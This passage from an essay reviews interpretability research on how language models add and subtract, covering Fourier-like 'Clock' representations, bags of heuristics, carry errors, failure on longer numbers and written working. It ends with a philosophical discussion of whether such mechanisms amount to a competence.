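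GPT-J falls well short of this, getting 19.5% of its sums wrong. More than half of its wrong answers are numbers, and 73.6% of those are off by exactly 10, so GPT-J misses by 10 on at least 7% of all sums. A misplaced range produces this kind of error. Errors of less than 10, which would suggest a wrong last digit, make up at most about a quarter of the wrong numbers.

The estimate can't be too crude, however. If the size path used only the tens digits of 36 and 59, it could only place the sum between 80 and 98, which leaves both 85 and 95 possible. The path needs some information about the units digits to rule out 85. That information takes the place of carrying, because an estimate based on "near 36" and "near 60" already includes most of what the units contribute. GPT-J's errors show no significant sign that it adds only the tens digits and leaves out the carried ten.

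GPT-J need not have the same two paths as Claude, though, because the Clock also determines the last digit more reliably than the size.

### What would count as an algorithm

Whether such a method is an algorithm depends on how much the word demands. A fairly strict definition of a unified algorithm has four conditions:

- It covers every input in its domain.
- It takes the same steps each time.
- Its later steps use values that earlier steps produced.
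- It is correct by design. If every step works as intended, the answer is right for every input, not just for most.

Researchers have only partly tested whether these mechanisms cover every input. The two-path method needs a table entry for each of the 100 pairs of last digits, and Lindsey and colleagues discuss only a few, mainly the one for 6 and 9. The Clock has no gaps in principle because every number has an angle, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it only on numbers below 100. If the bag of heuristics has gaps, they are probably not the main cause of Llama3-8B's errors, since the sums it gets wrong match no fewer heuristic neurons than the sums it gets right.

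The Clock is the strongest candidate for a method that takes the same steps each time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with 55 + 71 in a small network that adds modulo 113. The network rotates by 55 steps and then by another 71, passing the starting point and ending at 13, so it needs no separate rule for totals above 112. The evidence that GPT-J takes the same steps for every sum is weaker. The patching results are averages over sums that the model gets right, and some of those sums could be computed differently without this showing in the average.

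Using different table entries for 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 shouldn't disqualify the two-path method as an algorithm, because a child adding in columns also recalls different facts for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. In a bag of heuristics, the active neurons also differ from problem to problem, but the only step that clearly stays the same is adding up their contributions.

Claude clearly uses intermediate values, for example when it completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9 by default. When other features indicate that the calculation continues, the features for 4 + 5 also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Llama-3.1-8B does something similar when it computes a sum and then converts it into a month. Heuristic neurons that act directly on the logits don't use such intermediate values.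 Indirect heuristics might, but Nikankin and colleagues didn't trace which later neurons use their outputs.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* hints at the order in which these values appear. It converts the internal state of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers, into a provisional answer after each layer. On additions with larger numbers, these answers get much closer to the right size around layer 28, and the exact sum usually appears around layers 35 to 40. This would make sense if the model first estimated the size and then chose the number, but the last digit could be present much earlier in a form that this method can't detect.

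The Clock and the two-path method are both correct by design. The Clock adds angles, which gives the right total for any two numbers. The two-path method works because any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one with a given last digit. Errors therefore come from imprecise values or faulty steps.

An ideal bag of heuristics would meet this condition. In an ideal one, each neuron is active only when its pattern is true of the answer, and it adds the same amount to the logit of every number that fits the pattern. The right answer fits all the active patterns, so no other number can have a higher logit, and none can tie with it unless it also fits them all. The patterns don't need to look orderly. The remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, for example, are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000. Only 158 has remainders 4, 4 and 2.

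Llama's actual neurons are less reliable. Some fail to respond to sums that fit their pattern, and the model gets the right answer only if enough other neurons compensate, so its method is correct only on average. The circles in GPT-J are also imprecise, so it would be unfair to compare real heuristic neurons with an ideal Clock. A fair test would measure how often each kind of component goes wrong in the same model on the same sums.

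By these standards, the two-path method is an algorithm for two-digit addition if its table is complete and its size estimates are good enough. The Clock is an algorithm if the model really performs the rotation. A bag of heuristics can also qualify, even with narrow rules, if the rules cover every case and are reliable, and if later steps use their results.

### Three ways to reconcile the accounts

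The heuristic, Clock and two-path accounts could be competing descriptions, with at most one true of any given model. They could instead describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, or models could use several mechanisms at once.

The best argument that the two accounts compete comes from Llama3-8B. In an appendix, Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the addition neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in this model have activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J. For instance, a neuron that responds only to results from 150 to 180 lacks the regularly repeating activation expected of a Clock neuron. If neurons like this account for most of Llama's addition, the Clock is a poor description of how Llama adds.

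The Clock and heuristics accounts may both be correct, because different models or operations could use different methods. The detailed evidence for the Clock comes from addition in GPT-J, while the evidence for heuristics comes mainly from Llama and covers all four operations. To show a real conflict, researchers would have to apply both descriptions to the same neurons and find that only one predicts the effects of interventions.

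The idea that the accounts describe one mechanism at two levels has some mathematics behind it. A neuron that detects sums ending in 5 has an activation that repeats every ten numbers. One can write an ideal detector of this kind exactly as a sum of waves:

$$D_5(n) = \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{T \in \{10,\,5,\,10/3,\,5/2\}} \cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{T} + \frac{1}{10}\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{2}$$

This equals 1 when $n$ ends in 5 and 0 for every other whole number. Four of its five periods are 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, the ones Zhou and colleagues found to be strongest in GPT-2-XL. Detectors can also combine to form a circle. Ten neurons, one for each last digit, could have output vectors that point to the ten positions on a period-10 circle. When the neuron for 5 is active, it would move the model's state to the position of 5. A researcher would call this neuron a heuristic after examining it alone,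 but would see a Fourier feature after examining all ten together. Similarly, the response of a neuron that detects a broad range of results could be one peak of a wave with a long period.

Small networks provide direct evidence for this kind of organization. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that each neuron in a two-layer network responds to a single frequency. Neurons with the same frequency peak at different points, arranged symmetrically so that unwanted parts of their outputs cancel. Together they compute the exact sum, which none of them could do alone.

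The best evidence in a language model comes from the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the Fourier features for every period from 2 to 150. Each vector best matched the features for the period at which that neuron's own activation repeats. Unrelated heuristics would be unlikely to produce this match in all 28 neurons.

The main objection to the two-level view is that translating between the descriptions is too easy. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit can be written as a sum of waves, whether or not the model uses a circle. This makes the two accounts compatible, but only experiments can show that both are true of a model. The view also fits some heuristics badly. For example, the division neurons that respond to several unrelated results have no obvious place on a circle.

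There is also evidence that models use several mechanisms at once. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a shortcut also contributed. Arithmetic might involve a similar mixture. After Feucht and colleagues removed the 28 neurons, Llama still got 24.1% of additions right. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* suggests that easier sums may use different mechanisms, because in GPT-NeoX-20B the answers to sums with small numbers can appear as early as layer 26.

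These results have simpler explanations, though. Removing part of a single mechanism would also leave the model with some accuracy, and the 28 neurons may be only part of one. Easy sums might appear earlier because the same mechanism finishes sooner on them. Claude's two paths also don't count as two mechanisms in this sense, since neither can produce 95 alone. A model with two complete methods should still answer correctly after researchers disable either one. If the paths are two halves of one method, disabling the size path should cause errors of ten or more, and disabling the last-digit path should cause smaller ones.

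The two-level view has the strongest support for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, because researchers have found individual neurons with simple patterns and shown how those neurons work together. Other mechanisms may also contribute. The evidence is much weaker for multiplication and division, where the heuristics are harder to fit into a larger structure.

### Heuristics all the way down

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online post, extends the bag of heuristics idea from arithmetic to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. Each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. According to the hypothesis, a network generalizes when it combines these heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training.

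One precedent is OthelloGPT, a 25-million-parameter network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It trained only on lists of random legal moves, but researchers can read the state of the board from its internal values. When they edit those values, its predictions change to match the edited board. This might suggest that the network has learned a compact set of rules for the game.

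*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 research program, reaches a different conclusion. In Othello, a player can move to an empty square if it is next to a straight line of the opponent's pieces that ends in one of the player's own. There are 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal in this way. In three of the network's eight layers, neurons that each promote a single move detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly.

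The network also seems to use rules about small areas to work out the state of the board. For example, if a player moves to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The report's best guess is that OthelloGPT uses only a bag of independent heuristics, though its evidence doesn't rule out that the network has also learned a single succinct algorithm. OthelloGPT's top prediction is an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, while a simple program for the game would never make this mistake.

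One reader of the report replied that an algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics when all its steps happen at once. The reader gave the example of a standard electronic circuit for addition, in which each part does a simple logical operation and none looks like an algorithm for adding. An ordinary program that checks for legal moves also consists of many local checks. If a computer ran them all at once, someone looking inside could easily mistake them for unrelated rules. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the heuristics. If so, they may be a parallel version of an algorithm.

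OthelloGPT's pattern neurons could pass this test, because the rule for legal moves generates all 1,036 patterns. Another reader noted that the obvious way to work out the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, far more than eight layers allow. The network may therefore have to do many partial checks in parallel.

The same test applies to arithmetic. One sentence generates all 100 entries in a table of last digits: for each pair of digits, support answers that end in the last digit of their sum. Nobody has given a comparably short rule for the thousands of overlapping patterns that Nikankin and colleagues found.

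However, a short description isn't enough to make something an algorithm, because even a memorized table of sums can be described briefly as storing the total for every pair of numbers. An algorithm differs from a table in how many parts the model needs. A complete table for numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and one for numbers up to 999 has a million. A table of last digits has 100 entries in both cases, although the model must also estimate the size of the sum. Llama's 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to 10,000 different sums, so they can't be storing the answers one by one.

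Research on a chess engine provides evidence against the claim that networks rely purely on collections of simple heuristics. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) found that Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, represents the best future moves internally and that these representations are crucial to its output in some positions.

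*The Heuristics Hypothesis* can accommodate this result because it allows heuristics to combine into some form of search. But that flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to test, since, as the post acknowledges, a large enough bag of heuristics can describe almost any computation. Nikankin and colleagues' claim about arithmetic is easier to test because they describe the combination as unordered. Their claim would be wrong if later neurons depended on earlier ones in the same regular way across many sums, even if every neuron had a correct heuristic label.

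## Where accuracy breaks down: carries and long numbers

Most of the sums so far had answers that fit in a single token, so the model produced all the digits at once. Longer answers take several tokens. Llama 3 splits 355748 into 355 and 748, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write every number one digit at a time. These models write from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model must already account for the carry from the units, which causes another carry from the tens.

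People who add on paper avoid this problem by starting with the units. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in text in any order, explains why this helps. Once a column's answer digit is written, it shows whether that column carried. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so a 0 in the tens place of the answer means that a carry came in from the units and another went on to the hundreds, while a 9 would mean there was no carry. Each new digit therefore depends only on its own column and the one just finished. A model that starts on the left doesn't have that finished column and may have to look ahead through the whole number.

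### A lookahead of one digit

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that language models look ahead only one digit. The researchers first tested which digits of a three-digit answer a model represents internally just before it writes the first one. In Mistral and Gemma, linear probes could read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit to some extent, but they recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time at every layer.

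Let $t_i$ be the sum of the digits in column $i$, counting the units as column 0, and let $c_i$ be the carry into that column. Ordinary addition then follows two rules:

$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10 \qquad\qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here $s_i$ is the answer digit, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each carry depends on the one before it, all the way back to the units. The proposed heuristic looks only at the next column and considers the smallest and largest carry that could enter it:

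$$\left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{or} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1} + m}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The smallest carry is always 0, and the largest is $m$, which is 1 when adding two numbers. The heuristic finds the right carry if both possibilities give the same result, and otherwise picks one at random.

In 147 + 285, the tens digits add up to 12, or 13 with a carry from the units. Either way, 1 carries to the hundreds, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, or 10 with a carry, so the first digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the units carry. They do, since 7 + 5 is 12, so the correct digit is 4, but the heuristic would give 3 half the time.

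### How well the lookahead explains the errors

Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the heuristic has to guess only when the total is 9. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict that it gets the first digit right in (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of cases. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%.

This close match is partly a coincidence, because the 19 totals aren't equally common. Ten of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9, so about 10% of random sums require a guess, and the heuristic should get only about 95% of first digits right. Three of the four measured scores are higher than that.

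Tests on selected sums show why. Each row below gives the share of 100 sums for which the model wrote the correct first digit.

| Example | Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units? | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | Less than 9 | No | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | Less than 9 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 | More than 9 | No | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | Yes | 77% | 81% |
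| 256 + 142 | 9 | No | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts. But a model that ignored the units completely could not tell the last two rows apart, so its accuracy on them would average 50%. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma 83.5%, so both models must be using some information about the units, though not reliably. A lookahead that becomes less accurate with distance fits these results better than one that stops after a single digit.

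Adding more numbers makes the carries larger and harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, so the heuristic's carry is a guess whenever the next column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9. The table compares the heuristic's predicted accuracy with the models' results on prompts without a worked example.

| Numbers to add | Predicted, first digit | Mistral, whole answer | Gemma, whole answer | Mistral, units digit | Gemma, units digit |
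|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 78.9% | 75.3% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 41.7% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 20.4% | 15.1% | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 32.9% | 21.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues found that the prediction matches the first digit well when the prompt includes a worked example. The prediction doesn't explain why accuracy on whole answers falls so quickly. No carry enters the units column, so the units digit requires no lookahead, yet Gemma gets it wrong in over 40% of sums of four numbers. These models evidently also have trouble adding several digits in a single column.

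Llama-3-8B got all the sums in the last two rows of the earlier table right. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to work out all the digits together. It has trouble when a carry crosses from one token to another. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, it has to write 223 before 016. The hundreds digits add up to 9, so the carry that turns 222 into 223 depends on a carry from the tens. On 100 sums of this kind, accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply. Longer tokens reduce the number of boundaries where this can happen, but don't solve the problem.

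### Where the carry is computed

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues used sums without carries to find the neuron groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In a further experiment on Llama-3-8B, they replaced one group's activations with those from a sum that had a carry. While the model was answering 347 + 231 = 578, they inserted the units group's activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the units group also controlled the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the model shifted mainly toward 572, which has the new units digit but the old tens digit. Swapping the tens group gave a similar result.

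They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. The tens neurons might instead work out the carry directly from the two original numbers, which the swap didn't change. The Clock algorithm, which has no separate carrying step, would behave like this.

The same study examined Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, 70 to 90% of the neurons in each late layer respond to the hundreds column. Many also respond to the tens column in layers 28 to 31, but few do in later layers. No neurons passed the threshold for the units column. This pattern is consistent with a one-digit lookahead. However, these sums had no carries, so the test could have missed neurons that respond to the units only when a carry is in doubt.

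### Carry errors in larger models

Bie and colleagues tested much longer sums on larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of Claude's errors, 92.4% of Gemini's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, for example 555555 + 1234560 instead of 555555 + 123456. The other is a close carry error, where the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

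Close carry errors look like the lookahead failures in Mistral and Gemma, but the cause may be different. Bie and colleagues include the incoming carry in a column's total, so a total of 10 could come from 4 + 5 plus a carry, where a one-digit lookahead has to guess, or from 4 + 6, where it doesn't. A model with a strict one-digit lookahead should make mistakes only on columns like 4 + 5, while a model that roughly estimates everything to the right should make them on both. Counting these cases separately would help distinguish the explanations.

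*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a rough estimate. It finds that when a model gets a carry wrong, the model usually still has the right sum for the column. The model's internal state lies close to the boundary between two neighboring digits, so a small error is enough to shift the answer digit by 1.

Close carry errors also seem to occur largely independently of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it should correctly answer a sum containing $n$ close carries with probability $(1-p)^n$. About one column in five has a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. If the error rate were 5%, for example, the model would get 46% of such sums right. To test this, Bie and colleagues chose sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. The results matched the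 formula well for Gemma 3 27B and less well for some other models, several of which made fewer mistakes at the last close carry.

This pattern would result from either a general procedure with one slightly unreliable step or a bag of heuristics that sometimes gives the right digit too little support.

### Numbers longer than those in training

Nobody outside the companies knows how many long sums these commercial models saw in training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) avoided this uncertainty by giving smaller models extra training on 50,000 examples each of addition with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested each model on numbers within that length, 1 or 2 digits longer, and 3 or 4 digits longer.

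| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Ordinary text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Added number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
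| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Added number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Column labels (Abacus) | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Added number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Most of the models trained on ordinary text were nearly perfect on numbers up to the length used in training, but failed almost completely on longer ones. GPT-2 small and OPT-125M never learned the task well, scoring 30% and 36% even on numbers of up to six digits.

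Barman and colleagues tried six remedies and used the three in the table for addition. The column decoder lines up the digits of both numbers and produces the answer starting with the units. The added number features give the model more information about each number's size and digits, and extra training encourages it to represent carries and columns. The Abacus method marks which column each digit belongs to.

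They tried the other three remedies on a simpler task, deciding whether every number in a list is positive. One put the rule for checking the list into the prompt, another trained the model to write out its intermediate steps, and the last changed how the model calculates attention. Many of the six remedies let a model succeed over a wider range, but none removed the collapse.

The added features improved the model's internal representation of the sum. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe read the sum's last digit correctly 84.8% of the time with them and 12.7% without them, the latter barely better than chance. But accuracy fell to 0.1% on numbers of 18 or 19 digits. A good periodic representation is therefore not enough for adding longer numbers, although the probe was tested only on numbers below 1,000, so it doesn't measure how well the model represents much longer ones.

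### Whether a learned rule should fail gradually

Barman and colleagues argue that if a model had learned the rule for addition, it should apply it to longer numbers too, or at least get worse gradually as memory and precision became a problem. They take the sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that the models learned patterns tied to the lengths they saw.

However, a correct procedure can also fail suddenly if it runs out of something it needs. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly up to 99,999,999 and shows an error for anything larger because it can't hold more digits, even though its method of addition would still work. Similarly, a transformer trained on 20-digit numbers might have learned to add columns but not to find the 21st column, because its training never required it.

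The Abacus result supports this explanation. Abacus gives the model no information about how to carry, but it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on numbers 3 or 4 digits longer from 0% to 34.2%. Part of the failure must therefore have come from lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the training examples alone did not determine how the rule should extend. They accept that longer numbers test both representing the number and applying the procedure, and that their probes don't fully separate the two.

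*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) uses a test that could separate errors caused by number layout from those caused by carries. It trains tiny models on two-digit sums such as 49+07=056, then gives them numbers from the same range written with three digits, such as 049 for 49. The calculation is no harder, so any new errors must come from the layout. It then tests real three-digit sums, with and without a carry into the hundreds. Some of the errors that remain at the later stages depend on the carries, so layout doesn't explain all of them.

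The way digits are grouped also affects large models. GPT-5 does significantly better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. Its tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves a shorter token at the end when the length is not a multiple of three. Adding 99-digit numbers can therefore be easier for it than adding 98-digit numbers, although the rule for addition is the same. Bie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 did better when separators grouped the digits from the right.

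Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another reason why accuracy could fall steeply without any change of method. They suggest that small errors in attention build up as a task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task $c$, a noise level $r$, and the number of directions $q$ in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With $q = 2$, it simplifies to

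$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

For an invented noise level of 0.0005, this gives an accuracy of almost 100% at 10 digits, 99.3% at 20, 71% at 40 and 27% at 80. If errors were independent for each digit, a model with 99.3% accuracy at 20 digits would still have 97.3% accuracy at 80.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It usually fitted well but failed completely in one case. The good fits are only modest evidence for the proposed cause, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and can therefore match many curves that start flat and then fall.

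Such accumulated error is also too gradual to explain the collapse in the smaller models. If Llama-3.2-1B gets 94% of 15-digit sums right, the simplified formula predicts about 89% at 17 digits, but the model scores 0.1% on numbers of 16 and 17 digits. Something must change at the trained length. The cause could be the positions of the digits, or the model may never have learned a rule that extends beyond that length, and the sudden collapse alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

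### What written working changes

When a model writes out its working, it no longer has to guess a carry before it has reached the column that produces it. Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for doing this. At each step, the model adds the last digits of both numbers and the carry, puts the new digit at the front of the answer, and removes the digits it has used. For 147 + 255, the correct working would be:

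| Left of the first number | Left of the second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 255 | 0 | |
| 14 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 402 |

When a model writes out addition column by column, each step requires adding at most two digits and a carry, and the written carry is available to the next forward pass. A model that could only add one column at a time could therefore add numbers of any length, as long as it copied everything correctly and had enough room to write. Even if a bag of heuristics handled each column, the written steps together would follow a unified algorithm. Researchers who examined a single forward pass wouldn't find that algorithm, because it depends on many passes and the text between them.

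Models don't always follow the working they write. Barman and colleagues gave five open models the same sums with three prompts: one asked for only the answer, one asked for step-by-step working, and one contained the rule above. On 35-digit sums, Qwen3-32B got 26% right with the direct prompt, 14% with step-by-step working and 39% with the rule. The other four models did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two prompts at every length, with one exception.

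Qwen3-32B's working was also mostly wrong. It removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but wrote the right carry in only 49.4%, about what it would get by writing 0 every time. Of its 594 correct answers, only 28 matched the result of its working. For 55900 + 40560, for example, the working led to 100000, but the model still gave the correct answer, 96460. It presumably added the original numbers again when it wrote the answer. Qwen3's thinking mode was off, so these results may underestimate what the model can do with longer reasoning.

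Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found better evidence that written carries can affect a model's output. He tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from successive stages of its training, on sums with 2, 4 and 6 digits. Writing out the working significantly improved accuracy only for the final version, by 6.2 percentage points, though this gain was not significantly larger than the earliest version's. The earlier versions also did better when Dalton gave them the final version's working. Blocking the final version's attention to statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to comparable random statements.

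He had less success with carries inside the network. He could decode them with probes, but when he patched in activations from a sum with the opposite carry, the model never gave the predicted answer in 64 tests. These results cover only the responses the models finished, and the final version often failed to finish six-digit sums.

No published 2026 study seems to have compared the newest frontier models on long sums with and without written steps when tools are unavailable. The closest measurements come from Bie and colleagues, who asked for just the answer, and Raju and Netrapalli, who left the models' thinking turned on. Both studies used models from 2025, and accuracy fell in both as sums got longer. Their results aren't directly comparable, partly because a reasoning model can work through a sum in hidden steps even when the prompt asks for just the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better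 when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

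## Whether a competence needs a single procedure

When Gemini 2.5 Pro runs code to add two long numbers, the code does the adding. Llama3-8B can answer "226 - 68 =" in one forward pass without running code, so any credit for the answer, 158, belongs to the model. But the answer may come from a bag of heuristics, and whether thousands of narrow rules can be a competence depends on what makes something a competence.

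### Success because of ability

The epistemologist Ernest Sosa compares a person who forms a belief with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if the archer shoots skillfully. A shot can be both without hitting the target through skill, as when a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another gust happens to blow it back. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it is accurate because it is adroit, so this shot isn't apt. Likewise, he holds that a true belief is knowledge if it is true because the person formed it competently. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard finds this idea compelling, since success does seem to have a special value when it comes from ability.

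For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed, and a complete one has three parts. He illustrates them with competitive archery in *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016): the archer's skill, her shape (for instance, whether she is alert or tired), and her situation, which includes the distance to the target and the light. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, calls the innermost part, the skill, the seat. An archer keeps the seat of her competence while asleep, although she is in no shape to shoot.

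Sosa had people in mind, but his three parts fit a language model fairly well. The seat would be the model's weights, and the situation would include the wording of the prompt. Llama-3-8B gets many more products right when they are written in Python code than in symbols, which looks like the same seat in two situations. When a researcher sets some neurons to zero for a single run, the weights don't change, so the model is in bad shape for that run but hasn't lost the skill.

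John Greco defends a similar view in *Achieving Knowledge* (2010). On his definition, someone knows something if and only if she believes the truth about it because her belief comes from intellectual ability. "Because" is meant causally here, so her ability must explain why she got it right. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with Derek Jeter, the baseball player on the book's cover. Jeter doesn't always get a hit, but he gets one more often than most professionals, and when he hits a hard line drive we credit his skill. Greco's earlier *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2003) argued that to say someone knows something is partly to credit her with getting it right through her own abilities and not through luck.

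### What the definitions leave open

*No Work for Epistemic Dispositions* quotes two definitions of intellectual virtue. Sosa defines it, relative to an environment, as a disposition to believe correctly, and Greco as a disposition to achieve some result reliably. Neither definition includes a condition on how many mechanisms an ability may have. Both concern what the agent would do under certain conditions, so Llama3-8B would have the same disposition whether it used a column procedure or a bag of heuristics, as long as it would answer the same subtractions correctly.

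Greco's "because" could still require unity. An ability has to explain the success, and it can't do so if "the model can subtract" only means that it gets subtractions right. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. An appeal to competence would be just as empty if it rested only on a list of correct answers. Greco discusses a broader objection in *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology* (2012), that no single reading of "attributable to ability" meets all the needs of his theory.

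Sosa originally brought virtues into epistemology to unify separate principles of justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, for example when they come straight from experience. They seemed to need one principle for visual experience, another for hearing, and perhaps more for creatures with senses unlike ours, with nothing to connect them. Sosa proposed that all these principles describe intellectual virtues, which are stable dispositions that reliably lead to the truth.

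This sort of unity doesn't require a single mechanism. Sight and hearing work quite differently, but both reliably lead to true beliefs. Sosa required only that much unity among all competences, so it would be odd to require more within one. But if every reliable disposition counts as a competence, each of Llama's neurons might be a tiny one, and we would still need a reason to credit the answer 158 to anything larger than a single neuron.

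### Reasons to require unity

Errors in a bag of heuristics can cancel out, like the two gusts of wind. In the invented example for 226 - 68, a few misfiring neurons raised the total for 168 to 19, past the 18 for 158. Suppose a few others also misfire and bring that total back down to 16. The model answers 158, and most of its neurons have worked correctly, but without the lucky second error it would have answered 168. By Sosa's standard, the answer is accurate but not apt.

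Errors can cancel in a single procedure too, as when a pupil makes two slips in a column subtraction and still gets the right result. But the worry is more serious for a bag of heuristics, because every answer depends on a balance among many contributions. If the right answer usually has much more support than its rivals, a few misfiring heuristics won't change the output. Without measurements of the support for rival answers, nobody can tell how often Llama3-8B is right by luck.

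A more general argument for requiring a single procedure is that it gives the model's correct answers a common explanation. If the model subtracts column by column, that one fact explains why it answers 158 for 226 - 68 and 259 for 300 - 41. If it uses a bag of heuristics, one set of neurons produces 158 and a partly different set produces 259. There may then be thousands of small explanations and no general one, and saying that the model can subtract would restate its successes without explaining them.

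Another danger is defining a competence to fit whatever the model happens to get right. Llama3-8B gets 96% of subtractions right in the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested, so it would fail on about 1,800 of the 45,451 possible ones. If the competence were defined as subtracting every pair of numbers except those 1,800, the model would have it perfectly. Such a definition is harder to defend for a column procedure, which applies to all whole numbers and whose failures are failures of the procedure, than for a bag of heuristics, which has no obvious domain of its own.

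This objection is weaker than it looks, because the boundaries needn't come from the mechanism. As Gómez Alonso explains Sosa's view, a range of normal conditions determines whether someone has a competence. The practice of archery, not the way an archer's muscles work, sets the relevant distances and light. Similarly, anyone could specify "subtractions with numbers up to 300" before seeing the model's answers, and the model does well on that task. The list of 45,451 subtractions minus the 1,800 failures could only be drawn up after the test. Researchers can therefore avoid gerrymandering by fixing the task in advance, which doesn't require knowing how many procedures the model uses.

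### Block's machine with stored replies

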